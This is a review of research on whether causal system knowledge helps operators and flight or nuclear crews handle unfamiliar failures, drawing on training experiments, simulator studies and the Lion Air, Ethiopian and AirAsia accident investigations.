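Rules of thumb can improve one part of an operator's work and damage another. Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues tested this in *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*, using the same simulated cabin and 39 apprentice operators from Swiss chemical companies. All spent about four hours learning procedures. Nineteen also spent 25 minutes learning six general rules, while the others heard how the European space programme recruits astronauts.

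Three of the rules were about diagnosis, such as "Beware confusing one fault state with another!" The other three were about control, such as "Take action even if the situation is unfamiliar!" A week later, the apprentices ran the cabin for 70 minutes. The researchers put the rules on cards, posters and a large wall projection, so the apprentices who had learned them did not have to remember them.

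| | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses of practised faults | 29.6% | 48.3% |
| Wrong diagnoses of new faults of a familiar kind | 44.4% | 58.3% |
| Time out of limits during new faults of a familiar kind | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Time out of limits during the hardest faults | 21.6% | 16.3% |

The rules reduced wrong diagnoses, but people who had them kept the cabin less stable during unfamiliar faults. They also rated their fatigue higher, at 54 on a 100-point scale compared with 37 for the others. Their understanding of the system was no better. Sauer and colleagues suggest that the two sets of rules conflicted, since some encouraged people to stop and reflect while others told them to act.

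The apprentices with rules also had more relevant instruction than the others, who might have diagnosed faults better if they had spent the same time practising. This difference does not explain why the apprentices with rules had worse control. They may have concentrated so much on identifying the fault that they neglected the cabin.

The Hull experiment had the opposite result, in that system training was associated with slightly better control and slower diagnosis of new faults. Burkolter (2010), in *Training in process control*, concludes from a series of experiments that training affects fault-finding and control differently, and that instructors need to design training for each. Sauer's thesis cites earlier findings that people who are good at one are not necessarily good at the other.

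An instructor who wants operators to handle unfamiliar failures therefore has to decide what they should do first. If the plant is drifting towards a dangerous state, an exact diagnosis does little good unless the operator also stops the drift. The apprentices' more accurate diagnoses would be more useful if the plant were stable but the fault were still using up its water or fuel.

### Combining a search strategy with a model

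The largest reported gains come from teaching people both how a system works and how to search it for faults. Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo (2000), in *Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training*, studied technicians at work and then developed a course called Structured Troubleshooting. The course combined a fault-finding strategy that technicians could use on any equipment with a description of the particular system. The description divided the system into functions at several levels, so technicians could start with large blocks and move down to smaller ones.

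Technicians who had taken this course solved twice as many malfunctions as those with traditional training, in less time. The course was also shorter, which answers part of the objection that causal knowledge takes too long to teach. A course can leave out theory that technicians do not use when looking for faults.

The division into functions resembles the block diagram in Kieras and Bovair's lesson, but the course also gave explicit instructions for using it. A technician who finds that one block receives what it needs but produces nothing useful can ignore the other blocks and look inside that one. Because the course taught the strategy and the description together, its success does not show how much either would have achieved alone. Diagnosing faulty equipment, as the technicians did, is also a different job from keeping a running plant within limits.

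Knowledge of a plant's layout seems to help most at the start of a search for a fault. In one experiment, training in how to use the layout helped trainees choose which instrument readings to check before making a diagnosis, but it did not make their diagnoses more accurate. They may have needed other knowledge to choose between the remaining possible faults.

Ham, Han and Yoon (2007), in *The training effects of principle knowledge on fault diagnosis performance*, drew on model-based reasoning to compare knowledge of principles with procedural knowledge. In this artificial intelligence method, a program compares a device's behaviour with a model of how it should work. LG Electronics used the findings to develop an expert system for diagnosing faults in cathode-ray tubes, the picture tubes in older televisions. That is some evidence that knowledge of principles is useful in diagnosis, but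 operators, unlike a program, may forget it or become distracted when applying it.

### Why the results differ

The experiments varied in several ways at once, so no single comparison can explain all the results.

| Experiment | What people had to do | Practice in using causal knowledge | Effect of teaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLANT | Control a network of tanks and diagnose its faults | Little | No apparent benefit |
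| The Hull cabin experiment | Control five coupled subsystems and diagnose their faults | Predicting and explaining the effects of faults | Somewhat better control of unfamiliar faults, but slower diagnosis |
| Patrick and Haines | Diagnose faults in a chemical plant | Practice in finding faults | Better diagnosis of new faults, but only in familiar categories |
| Kontogiannis and Linou | Diagnose faults in a plant | Discovering diagnostic rules | Better than rules alone when the task changed slightly |
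| Schaafstal and colleagues | Find malfunctions in equipment | A strategy for searching the system | Twice as many malfunctions solved, though the course taught both strategy and system |

Coupling explains only part of the pattern. PLANT may have been so simple that teaching its principles added little, but Kieras and Bovair's starship panel was simpler still, and people benefited greatly from knowing its connections. They had almost no basis for guessing how the panel worked, whereas a network of tanks offers some clues. Coupling makes causal knowledge more valuable, but it also increases the damage someone can do with incomplete knowledge. It made errors more serious in the cabin, where people who intervened too much could disturb subsystems that had been working.

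The benefit of causal teaching also depends on how new the fault is. Patrick and Haines found that it helped with new faults only when they resembled familiar ones. The Hull figures for the first test show a similar pattern. The procedure group spent more than twice as long out of limits as the system-trained group on new faults of a familiar kind, but only 7 per cent longer on the hardest faults. The sample was too small to support a firm conclusion, and Hockey and colleagues did find a benefit for complex faults over the full session. Still, a person who has learned how leaks affect a system is much better prepared for a new leak than for a fault that also disables the controls.

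Differences in how much people practised applying the knowledge fit the results best. PLANT provided little such practice and showed no benefit, while most of the courses that improved diagnosis made people use what they had learned to find faults. Yet the system-trained participants at Hull had hours of such practice and gained little, so practice cannot be enough by itself. None of these experiments taught two groups the same couplings and let only one practise using them on faults, which would be a more direct test.

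The remaining difference is whether people had to run the plant while looking for the fault. The clearest benefits come from experiments where diagnosis was the main or only task. In the cabin, people had to reason, respond to alarms and remember to check a tank while the air was getting worse. Causal knowledge can help people find a remedy in such conditions, but it does not increase the attention they have for carrying it out.

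On this evidence, causal knowledge helps with unfamiliar failures if the failure is not too different from what people have practised and they have learned to use the knowledge as well as recite it. The size of the benefit in a running plant is much less certain. The main direct evidence comes from a single group of 25 people, and individual ability could easily have affected the results in groups of seven and ten. Frank and Kluge (2017) point to studies in which general mental ability and memory affected how well people retained what they had learned.

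Most of these participants were also students, apprentices or other beginners, and those in the cabin experiments had only four to six hours of training. Experienced operators have had years to build up knowledge of a plant, including some that nobody taught them. Industry has produced little evidence on how training affects such operators. Kluge, Sauer and colleagues (2009) found in *Designing training for process control simulators* that organisations used simulators in very different ways, often with little theory or evidence to guide them, and that few researchers had rigorously tested whether the training worked.

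## Whether crews can use what they know under pressure: the simulator studies

Beginners may fail to diagnose a fault because they don't know enough about the system, but professional crews may know enough and still fail because surprise, a heavy workload or attention to the wrong instrument keeps them from using their knowledge. If that is the usual reason, further lessons on how subsystems interact will do little good, and airlines and plants should instead give crews more practice under pressure or a lighter workload.

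The cabin experiment at Hull gave this explanation some support. Participants sometimes failed to handle a fault even though they could explain how, and noise impaired the system-trained group more than the procedure-trained group.

But missing knowledge can also cause surprise. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's definition of unexpected events as those that surprise pilots by violating their expectations. Pilots' expectations come from their mental models, so a pilot with a poor model of the aircraft will be surprised more often.

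### What would separate the two explanations

Suppose a crew fails to diagnose a fault. Researchers can look for three kinds of evidence about why:

| Evidence | If the crew lacked the knowledge | If pressure kept the crew from using it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the fault afterwards, with no time limit | They still cannot explain it | They explain it easily |
| Where they looked during the event | At the right reading, without seeing what it meant | Somewhere else, or at the right reading too late |
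| The same fault with more time or fewer other tasks | They do little better | They work it out |

The evidence on where people look is the hardest to interpret, because knowledge also guides attention. In *What's it doing now?*, a presentation of Boeing's research on confusing automation, Mumaw (2000) describes monitoring as closely tied to knowledge of how the system behaves. If an eye tracker showed the operator of the closed tank ignoring the water flow, the reason may be that the operator does not know the flow affects the pressure.

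### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment on surprise by Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies appeared as they do in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways.

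These pilots knew the right procedures. Williams noticed that some became flustered, which fits the explanation that pressure impaired them. Geven thought they had never learned to recognise an emergency in its different forms, because routine drills tell pilots what is coming. We cannot tell from the experiment which mattered more, because a pilot can perform a familiar drill perfectly without understanding how the emergency produces its symptoms.

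A Dutch experiment tested whether less predictable training would help. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which handled very differently from the aircraft they were used to. If one engine loses power, the other turns the aircraft to one side and makes it roll. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and ailerons, but these controls have less effect as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, they cannot hold the aircraft against full power from one engine, and adding power makes the roll worse.

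All the pilots practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. Ten knew what would fail and repeated each kind of failure several times before moving on to the next. The other ten practised the failures in a mixed order, with varied timing, wind and side affected. They knew only that something would go wrong, and learned what it was after their first attempt.

All the pilots then faced a new combination of failures. The right engine gradually lost 60 per cent of its power, the left engine faltered for a moment, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. In the predictable group, four pilots lost control in the air, and three pilots added power when they could no longer stop the roll.

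The pilots with varied practice also found the events easier to understand and less surprising. But they did no better in a separate test in which the airspeed reading gradually fell below the true speed. If varied practice had made them better at coping with surprise in general, it should have helped there too, although a modest benefit could be hard to detect with ten people in each group. The results suggest that the pilots had learned how power, speed and control depend on one another.

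This experiment comes close to the comparison missing from the training experiments, because both groups learned about the same failures but only one had to work out which failure it faced. However, the experiment was short, and the test came straight after the practice. The researchers also moved three pilots between the groups to balance experience, so the assignment was not fully random.

Even varied training cannot cover every failure. Hancock and colleagues argue that advanced aircraft have too many possible states to write a checklist for each, and they expect serious surprises to become rarer and less alike as automation improves. If they are right, instructors should choose failures that teach pilots a relationship they can apply to other failures, as those in the Dutch experiment did.

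### What 747 pilots looked at

Mumaw and researchers from NASA and the University of Illinois, including Sarter, asked whether pilots lose track of their automation because they look in the wrong places or because they do not know enough to understand what they see. Twenty pilots from two American airlines, half of them captains, each flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter acting as the second pilot. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and tested their mental models of the automation after the flight.

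A NASA review of research on how pilots monitor describes a test in which the automation was in the wrong vertical navigation mode for an upcoming descent. The mode would hold the aircraft at its cruising altitude when it reached the point where it should start to descend. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure beforehand that the automation was in the right mode. Nine others looked at the mode name on the display but did nothing. The remaining seven either did not look at it or the eye tracker lost their gaze.

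So at least nine pilots had the information in view but did not act on it, and a misconception could explain why. According to a Boeing report quoted in AeroSafety World (2008), some pilots wrongly assume that every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude from the programmed flight plan. A pilot who believed this would see that vertical navigation was on and expect the descent to begin on time.

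Three times for each pilot, the researchers also displayed a mode that was wrong for that part of the flight. Pilots looked at the wrong mode on 31 occasions but pointed out the error only once. NASA suggests that the pilots may have looked without taking in what they saw, or may not have understood the modes well enough to realise that this one was wrong. Eye tracking cannot show which explanation is right, because people can look straight at something while thinking about something else.

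Other results are harder to explain by missing knowledge. When pilots changed a mode themselves, they failed to look at the display within 20 seconds in 34 per cent of cases. They had just selected the mode, so they must have known it should change, but they did not check that it had. When the automation changed the mode, they failed to look in 31 per cent of cases if they could expect the change and in 40 per cent if it was less expected.

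Pilots may also report what they expect the display to show without checking it. In a study by Bjorklund and colleagues, which the NASA review also covers, six crews flew a simulated Boeing 737 between Amsterdam and London. They were supposed to check each mode change on the display before calling it out, but they called out 114 of 146 changes without looking first. A pilot who understands the automation will usually be right without looking, but will not notice when the automation has done something else.

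The Boeing and university researchers concluded that gaps in pilots' understanding and displays that made the automation hard to follow both contributed to the monitoring failures. The flight was fairly ordinary, so extreme stress cannot explain the failures. But monitoring can also suffer on a long, quiet flight. According to NASA, people's attention can deteriorate after as little as 15 minutes, and telling them to stay vigilant does not prevent this.

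### A fuel leak behind failed automation

In an experiment at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, crews had to diagnose a fault over most of an hour. Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014), in *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, chose the fuel system of the Airbus A330, the same type of aircraft as Air Transat Flight 236, which ran out of fuel over the Atlantic. The A330's computers normally move fuel between the tanks without help from the pilots.

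Ten crews of two working A330 pilots took part, without knowing what the experiment was about. Each crew took over about two-thirds of the way through the cruise on a flight from Europe to the Caribbean. They had been briefed that one of the two fuel computers was out of service, which the rules allowed. During the flight, automatic fuel management failed completely, and fuel leaked at 1.5 kilograms a second. The crews could easily blame strange fuel readings on the failed computers and overlook the leak.

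Each session ended when the crew had run out of ideas for diagnosing the problem and had announced where they would land. The researchers then calculated how much fuel would have been left on arrival. The results varied widely:

| Measure | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel left on landing | 4,470 kg | 500 kg short |
| Share of the fuel exposed to the leak that escaped | 41% | 94% |
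| Fuel burned per nautical mile | 7.6 kg | 13.7 kg |
| Distance flown beyond the shortest possible diversion | 6% | 49% |

Seven crews would have landed with at least 2,500 kilograms of fuel. Two would have had about 410 and 510 kilograms left, and one would have run out before reaching the airport.

These measures depend on diagnosis to different degrees. By the time the researchers began scoring, crews had enough information to divert to the nearest suitable airport, even if they did not know what was wrong. A crew that flew much further than necessary had delayed the decision or chosen a more distant airport. But to save fuel from the leak, a crew had to work out how to manage the tanks and pipes by hand.

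Crews that did better tended to know more about the relevant technical details and to have a working mental model of the problem. They assumed the worst, read checklists through before starting them and knew the limits of the procedures. Some pilots understood fuel systems in general better than the A330's, but they could still use that understanding to apply the A330's checklists effectively.

Crews that did worse often misunderstood the system, made calculation errors or did not suspect an unlikely fault. Some followed one checklist after another, believing this would eventually reveal the problem. Each checklist changed the fuel system's settings, which made the original fault harder to see. Mohrmann and colleagues call this checklist bias. Distrust of the procedures was also associated with poor performance, so crews needed to know what a checklist was for and when to stop using it.

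Crews also had to judge how far to trust the automation. Some waited for the system to fix itself or kept resetting the computers. Others assumed that a computer was at fault, which discouraged them from considering a real leak. The better crews trusted the automation but compared its information with other sources.

Teamwork made a difference too. Pilots in the better crews checked each other's actions, set priorities and came up with several options. The weaker crews shared fewer ideas or divided the work so strictly that neither pilot could easily correct the other.

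Pilots showed signs of pressure in some sessions, such as swearing, holding on to a wrong memory of a display or becoming fixed on an incorrect diagnosis. But they rated their overall workload as low, though they rated its mental demands noticeably higher, and on average they felt fairly fresh afterwards. Overload and fatigue therefore cannot easily explain the large differences between crews.

Missing knowledge is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not prove it. Mohrmann and colleagues had no control group. They also did not test pilots' knowledge of the fuel system separately, but judged it from what the pilots said and did in the simulator and in interviews. A crew that handled the leak well could therefore seem more knowledgeable just because it did so. The researchers reduced this risk by classifying the behaviour before looking at the performance figures.

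They then ranked the crews and treated differences in behaviour between one crew and the next as causes of the better result. With ten crews and many kinds of behaviour, some differences would match the ranking by chance. This method therefore cannot establish Mohrmann and colleagues' conclusion that poor awareness of the automation led directly to worse decisions. Their definition of awareness also includes attitudes and teamwork, so knowledge may account for only part of the effect.

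Neither rank nor experience explained the overall differences in awareness, although the less experienced A330 pilots relied more on checklists. Pilots may learn little about an automated fuel system from years of normal flying.

### Nuclear crews whose procedures ran out

Nuclear crews have more detailed emergency procedures than pilots, and more people to carry them out. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (1994), Roth, Mumaw and Lewis examined whether these crews still need to work out what is happening. They ran two emergencies, each in two versions, on training simulators at two American plants. Up to 11 crews faced each version, for a total of 38 cases.

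In one emergency, water from the high-pressure reactor circuit leaked through valves into the low-pressure system that cools the reactor after a shutdown. A relief valve sent some of the water to a tank in the containment building. The tank burst and released radiation there. The same leak later caused a pipe in the low-pressure system to break, which released radiation in a neighbouring building.

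The crews reached a procedure step that required them to find and isolate the leak in the neighbouring building but gave no instructions for doing so. Of the 11 crews, eight realised that one leak accounted for all the symptoms. Two concluded that there were two separate leaks, and one had only a vague idea of the problem.

Noticing one early alarm made a large difference. The alarm, in the low-pressure system, sounded shortly before the reactor shut down and many other alarms followed. Six crews missed it. All five crews that noticed it checked the system's pressure and temperature, and four of them soon identified a problem there. Of the six that missed it, four identified the problem only after an instructor, playing a worker in the neighbouring building, telephoned with a strong clue.

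One crew missed the alarm but recovered without this help. Its members thought through which systems could be sending water to the burst tank, then found the alarm on a printout. They used their causal knowledge to work out where to look for the information they had missed.

Crews did not always act on what they knew. Ten of the 11 crews considered closing a valve that might stop the leak. Six decided to close it and four delayed, two of them because no procedure covered the action. Crews in this position may understand the fault well enough but not feel entitled to act. Teaching crews more about the plant would not solve this problem unless managers also made clear when they could depart from the written steps.

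At the other plant, Roth and colleagues switched off the alarm to make the leak harder to find. All nine crews they analysed still found the abnormal readings. Five realised early that the leak was not an ordinary one inside the containment building, because the reactor was losing water quickly but humidity and radiation in the building were too low. To notice this, the crews had to know how an ordinary leak would have affected those readings.

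This plant had a procedure for the leak, but only one crew reached it by the prescribed route. Six crews passed the step that checked for radiation in the neighbouring building before any appeared there, and they had no reason under the rules to go back. The other two never reached that step. Three of these eight crews decided to consult the leak procedure anyway, based on their own diagnosis.

In the other emergency, the steam generators lost their feedwater while a relief valve on the reactor circuit was leaking. Some crews restored the water supply and then returned to an earlier procedure with steps that would have cut it off again. Most of these crews recognised that the steps no longer made sense and did not follow them.

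The crews' judgement was less reliable when they had to weigh one danger against another. In one version, crews could start the emergency injection early, which would make up for the water escaping through the valve but might delay the return of the feedwater. Most did not realise they had a choice, and few considered both effects. In the other version, two crews at first wrongly blamed the valve's symptoms on the cooling of the plant, an explanation that fitted some of the readings, and decided against injection.

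Roth and colleagues concluded that crews still need to assess the situation for themselves, even when they have detailed procedures. The evidence for this is good, because the crews repeatedly had to do things that no step in the procedures required. But the researchers chose emergencies that would be hard to handle by procedure alone, so the results don't measure how often such events occur. The crews also expected something to go wrong, because they were in scheduled training, and a few included people who already knew about the event. Even so, at least one crew in every version had serious difficulty.

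There is still less evidence from control rooms than from cockpits. The NRC (2022) acknowledges that much of its guidance on human performance relies on research from fields such as aviation and defence, and only a limited amount of it relies on nuclear experiments.

### When there is time to reason

The nuclear crews could reason about causes because their emergencies developed over tens of minutes. But in an earlier, smaller study that Roth and colleagues describe, crews did most of this reasoning when the procedures required little of them. A computer program given the same events detected problems sooner because it did not also have to follow the procedures.

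A crew of four or five can ask one person to look for the cause while the others continue with the procedure. Having several people also makes it easier to correct a mistake. In the first leak scenario, three of the 11 crews replaced an implausible explanation with a better one, and each time the better one came from someone who had not suggested the first. Two pilots have less opportunity to divide the work this way, and someone working alone has none.

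In the fuel-leak experiment, the crews had time to reason, but they were losing fuel while they did so. At 1.5 kilograms a second, the leak drained 900 kilograms in ten minutes, and two of the crews would have landed with less than that left. The sensible course was to turn towards the nearest suitable airport first and continue the diagnosis on the way. Turning early did not require a diagnosis and left the crew with more choices if their first explanation was wrong.

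Other failures, such as a loss of cabin pressure, leave no time for this. In one run of the Dutch experiment with the light aircraft, the pilot lost control of the roll about five seconds after the speed fell below 85 knots. Nobody can be expected to work out how power and speed are related in five seconds. But the pilot had been flying with a failing engine for most of the previous two minutes, long enough to prepare a faster approach or plan to use less power.

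By the time they slowed to 80 knots, pilots with varied practice had reduced the power on the good engine to an average of 19 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the others. They had used what they knew before the dangerous moment arrived. Causal knowledge can therefore help even in a fast emergency if the crew uses it to anticipate what will happen next.

If the danger is seconds away, only an automatic system or a practised response is likely to work. The crew needs to have practised recognising the emergency as well as responding to it. If a first action is safe whatever the cause, the crew should take it before trying to diagnose the fault. Emergencies are hardest when the crew has only a few minutes and the right first action depends on the cause. A crew can handle these only if it has already practised telling the possible causes apart.

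## What aviation investigations show

Accident investigators study crews who were in real danger and had not expected anything to go wrong, whereas pilots in a simulator know they are safe and usually expect a problem. Investigators can learn from flight recorders, often to the second, what the aircraft did, which controls moved and what the pilots said. With the wreckage and maintenance records, this is usually enough to reconstruct how a fault spread from one subsystem to another. It is much harder to establish what the pilots understood, particularly if they died.

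### Hindsight and missing successes

The reader of an accident report knows from the first page which instrument reading mattered, but the crew saw it among dozens of others. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that knowing how an event turned out makes people judge that outcome to have been more likely, and that they are largely unaware of this effect. A fault that looks obvious in a report may therefore have been hard to recognise in the cockpit.

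Investigators also see an unrepresentative sample of failures. When a crew deals with a fault and lands safely, often nobody writes a full report, whether the crew understood the fault or just followed a checklist that worked. Most of the pilots Sarter and Woods questioned forgot about the autothrottle, for example, but presumably few pilots with that gap in their knowledge have an accident because of it. Counting the accidents in which pilots lacked knowledge therefore cannot show how many accidents the knowledge would prevent.

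Accidents have more than one cause. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first 737 MAX accident. These included poor training, poor design and poor maintenance, so people can cite the list to blame any one of them.

A more useful test is to ask what the crew would have done differently at a particular moment if they had known how the subsystems affected one another. If they would have done nothing differently, or could not have done it in time, a lack of causal knowledge did not decide the outcome. If they would have acted differently, the next question is whether a better procedure would have led them to the same action, or whether a design change could have removed the problem. The answers are judgements, because nobody can repeat the flight, but they are firmer when another crew has faced the same fault.

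### One false sensor on the 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 aboard. In both aircraft, a sensor on the left side of the nose gave a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

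Several subsystems relied on that sensor, so one fault produced a variety of symptoms:

| What the Lion Air pilots could notice | How the false angle produced it |
|---|---|
| The captain's control column shook, which warns of a stall | The left stall-warning computer treated the angle as true |
| Alerts said that the two sides disagreed about airspeed and altitude | The computers on each side use their own sensor to correct these readings |
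| An alert concerned the feel of the controls | The two halves of the system that sets how heavy the column feels no longer matched |
| The nose kept trying to drop after the flaps came up | MCAS was moving the stabiliser |

Pilots trim the aircraft by moving the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, until they no longer have to push or pull on the column. Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like the previous 737. It worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, and could push the nose down for about nine seconds at a time. A pilot could stop it with the trim switch on the column, but MCAS could start again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a large angle of attack.

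Barshi, Degani and colleagues point out in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that the Lion Air crew were confused before MCAS activated. The captain's control column started shaking as the aircraft left the runway, and alerts followed within seconds. The 737's left and right instruments are largely separate, so the pilots had to work out for themselves which side was wrong. The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, but the first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that they completed it.

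Raising the flaps, a normal step after take-off, armed MCAS, and the pilots had no way of knowing this. When the nose began to drop, the captain ordered the flaps partly down again and trimmed the nose back up. MCAS could not act while the flaps were down, but someone raised them again, without any discussion in the published transcript. The captain then countered MCAS 21 times and kept the aircraft flying, apparently without telling the first officer. When the captain handed over the controls, the first officer did not trim enough to counter MCAS, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

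Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals, and a mental model that was correct for earlier 737s could also have misled the pilots. On those aircraft, pulling the column back normally activates a switch that stops the electric trim from pushing the nose down. On the 737 MAX, MCAS disabled that switch because MCAS was meant to act while the pilot was pulling. Barshi and colleagues explain that pulling back would therefore stop a faulty autopilot but not MCAS, and that the pilot could not tell which of them was moving the stabiliser.

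### The crew that landed the same aircraft

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018), the preliminary report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how a different Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the night before the accident. After the aircraft had trimmed itself nose-down several times, the captain turned off the electric trim with a pair of cut-out switches. The captain turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off for the rest of the flight. The crew trimmed by hand, using a wheel beside the seats, and flew on to Jakarta with the control column still shaking.

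These pilots had been told no more about MCAS than the crew who died the next morning. The cut-out switches are part of the 737's standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves without a command. The flight is therefore good evidence that a crew could stabilise the aircraft by following an existing procedure, without diagnosing the fault. It is weaker evidence that the procedure was adequate, because a third pilot was travelling in the cockpit and could watch while the other two flew.

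Pilots learn to expect a runaway stabiliser to keep moving, but MCAS moved it for a few seconds, stopped when the captain trimmed with the thumb switch, and started again. Each time the switch worked, the fault looked less like the one in the checklist. Knowing about MCAS could have solved this problem, because it would have explained the stopping and starting and given the captain two good responses: leaving the flaps down or using the cut-out switches. A procedure that described the intermittent pattern would probably have worked as well.

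After landing in Jakarta, the earlier crew told the mechanics about the airspeed, altitude and control-feel alerts, but not about the shaking column or their use of the cut-out switches. A crew that understood that a single sensor could cause all these symptoms would have had more reason to report them together. Causal knowledge might therefore have helped even though the procedure had already saved the flight.

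### Flying with guidance after Lion Air

Within ten days of the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the MAX's flight manual. The instructions listed the symptoms that a false angle-of-attack reading could produce and told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. The order did not name MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines in a separate message a few days later.

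The Ethiopian crew therefore had a better chance than the Lion Air crew. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the first officer suggested the cut-out switches and the captain agreed. The switches stopped MCAS's next command from moving the stabiliser. But the stabiliser was still in a nose-down position, and the engines were still at take-off thrust. As the aircraft accelerated, the force of the air on the stabiliser grew until the pilots could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently turned the electric trim back on and used it only briefly. MCAS then acted again, and the aircraft dived.

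If the pilots had better understood how thrust, electric trim and the manual trim wheel affected one another, they might have trimmed the nose up electrically before cutting power to the trim, and reduced thrust so that they could still turn the wheel. Boeing's guidance mentioned using the electric trim first, but only in a note and as an option. An explicit instruction to trim, slow down and then cut the power would have been easier for two pilots to follow while they dealt with a shaking control column and a series of alerts.

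Investigators disagree about how much the crew's actions mattered. According to Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators*, Ethiopia argued in its final report that manufacturers assume crews can quickly diagnose an abnormal situation, but that a very unusual one can cause "a total loss of understanding". France's investigation bureau, the BEA, replied that the crew's inadequate actions had contributed, especially before MCAS first activated, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. The French and American investigators also suggested that the airline had not made sure its pilots were properly trained in Boeing's recommended response.

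The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also thought Ethiopia's report gave the wrong cause for the sensor failure. Ethiopia attributed it to electrical defects from the factory, and the NTSB to an impact, most likely with a bird. After Ethiopia left the NTSB's comments out of the final report, the NTSB published them itself, which is unusual (NTSB, 2022). All these bodies had an interest in the outcome, since Boeing is American and the airline was Ethiopian. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that mistakes in design and certification created the conditions for the disaster, and none of these bodies seriously disputed that.

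The French objection concerns the minutes before MCAS activated. The memory items for unreliable airspeed call for turning off the autothrottle and setting a known pitch and a moderate thrust. Had the crew done that, which did not require knowing why, the aircraft would have been slower when they needed the trim wheel. The guidance gave the Ethiopian crew the name of the right procedure, but the outcome also depended on a basic drill for a different symptom of the same fault. Since it is unclear how well the pilots had absorbed the guidance, comparing them with the Lion Air crew cannot show how much an explanation of MCAS helps.

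### What Boeing and the regulators changed

FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the 2018 order, which had relied only on a change to the manual. The new order required new flight-control and display software, wiring changes, a test of the sensors and revised procedures. Boeing says that with the new software, MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false angle, and never pushes harder than a pilot can overcome with the column.

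The certification of the longer 737 MAX 10 in October 2026 set deadlines for adding further protections to the rest of the fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Newly certificated 737s must have them from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. The protections are an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which adds a synthetic source of the reading, and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents of both (FAA, 2025). A crew with one faulty sensor could then stop the control column from shaking to warn of a stall while they diagnosed the rest of the problem.

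Regulators, like pilots, lacked causal knowledge. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA reviewed what Boeing had submitted about MCAS. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* quotes the conclusion that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood "how interactions with other systems could impact the safety of the airplane". Supporters of procedures rely on engineers to supply that knowledge, but the FAA's engineers could not have checked whether Boeing had done so.

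### AirAsia 8501 and the circuit breakers

An Indonesia AirAsia Airbus A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore crashed into the Java Sea on 28 December 2014, killing all 162 people aboard. The events leading to the crash began with a cracked solder joint in the unit that limits how far the rudder can move at high speed. Indonesian investigators published their final report in 2015 and found 23 maintenance entries about this system from the previous year.

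Contact across the crack was intermittent, so the same caution appeared four times in about 15 minutes. The first three times, the crew followed the instructions on the screen and turned each of the two flight augmentation computers off and on again with its button. These computers control the rudder limit, among other things. In this procedure, only one is off at a time, and the other takes over its work.

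After the fourth caution, the flight recorder showed a different pattern, in which both computers lost power. This matched what happens when someone pulls their circuit breakers on the ground. The investigators could not establish from the recordings who had done this. But three days earlier the captain had watched a mechanic clear the same caution by resetting a circuit breaker while the aircraft was parked.

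The interruption has no effect on flight when the aircraft is on the ground. In the air, losing both computers disconnected the autopilot and the automatic thrust, and the flight controls reverted to a mode that does not prevent a stall. The rudder moved two degrees to the left and the aircraft began to roll. Nobody touched the controls for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft had banked 54 degrees. The first officer then pulled back hard on the sidestick. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and fell, while the first officer still mostly pulled back. The captain said "pull down", which was ambiguous, and pushed forward on the other stick. The two sticks on an Airbus are not connected, and the computers add their movements together unless one pilot presses a button to take priority.

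A pilot who knew what else depended on these computers would have had a good reason to leave the breakers alone. The original fault was minor and required only gentle use of the rudder, which airline pilots hardly use at cruising speed anyway. Airbus told crews in its manual to consider and fully understand the consequences before resetting a computer that was not on the manual's list. The investigators observed that no Airbus document described the consequences of this reset, and that a pilot would need a good understanding of the system to foresee them.

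The manual relied on causal knowledge that it did not supply. A flat prohibition would have worked just as well and been easier to remember and obey. The captain seems to have learned how to do the reset by watching the mechanic, without learning the condition that made it safe. This is one of the clearer examples of a practised action becoming dangerous in a new setting, although the link between the mechanic's reset and the one in flight is an inference.

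Once the aircraft began to roll, the pilots needed to recognise the upset and recover by hand, and theoretical knowledge of rudder limiters would not have helped them. According to Airbus's training manual, crews did not need to practise such recoveries because the flight controls protected the aircraft, but that reasoning held only while the protection was working. The airline could also have prevented the sequence of events by finding and replacing the unit with the cracked joint.

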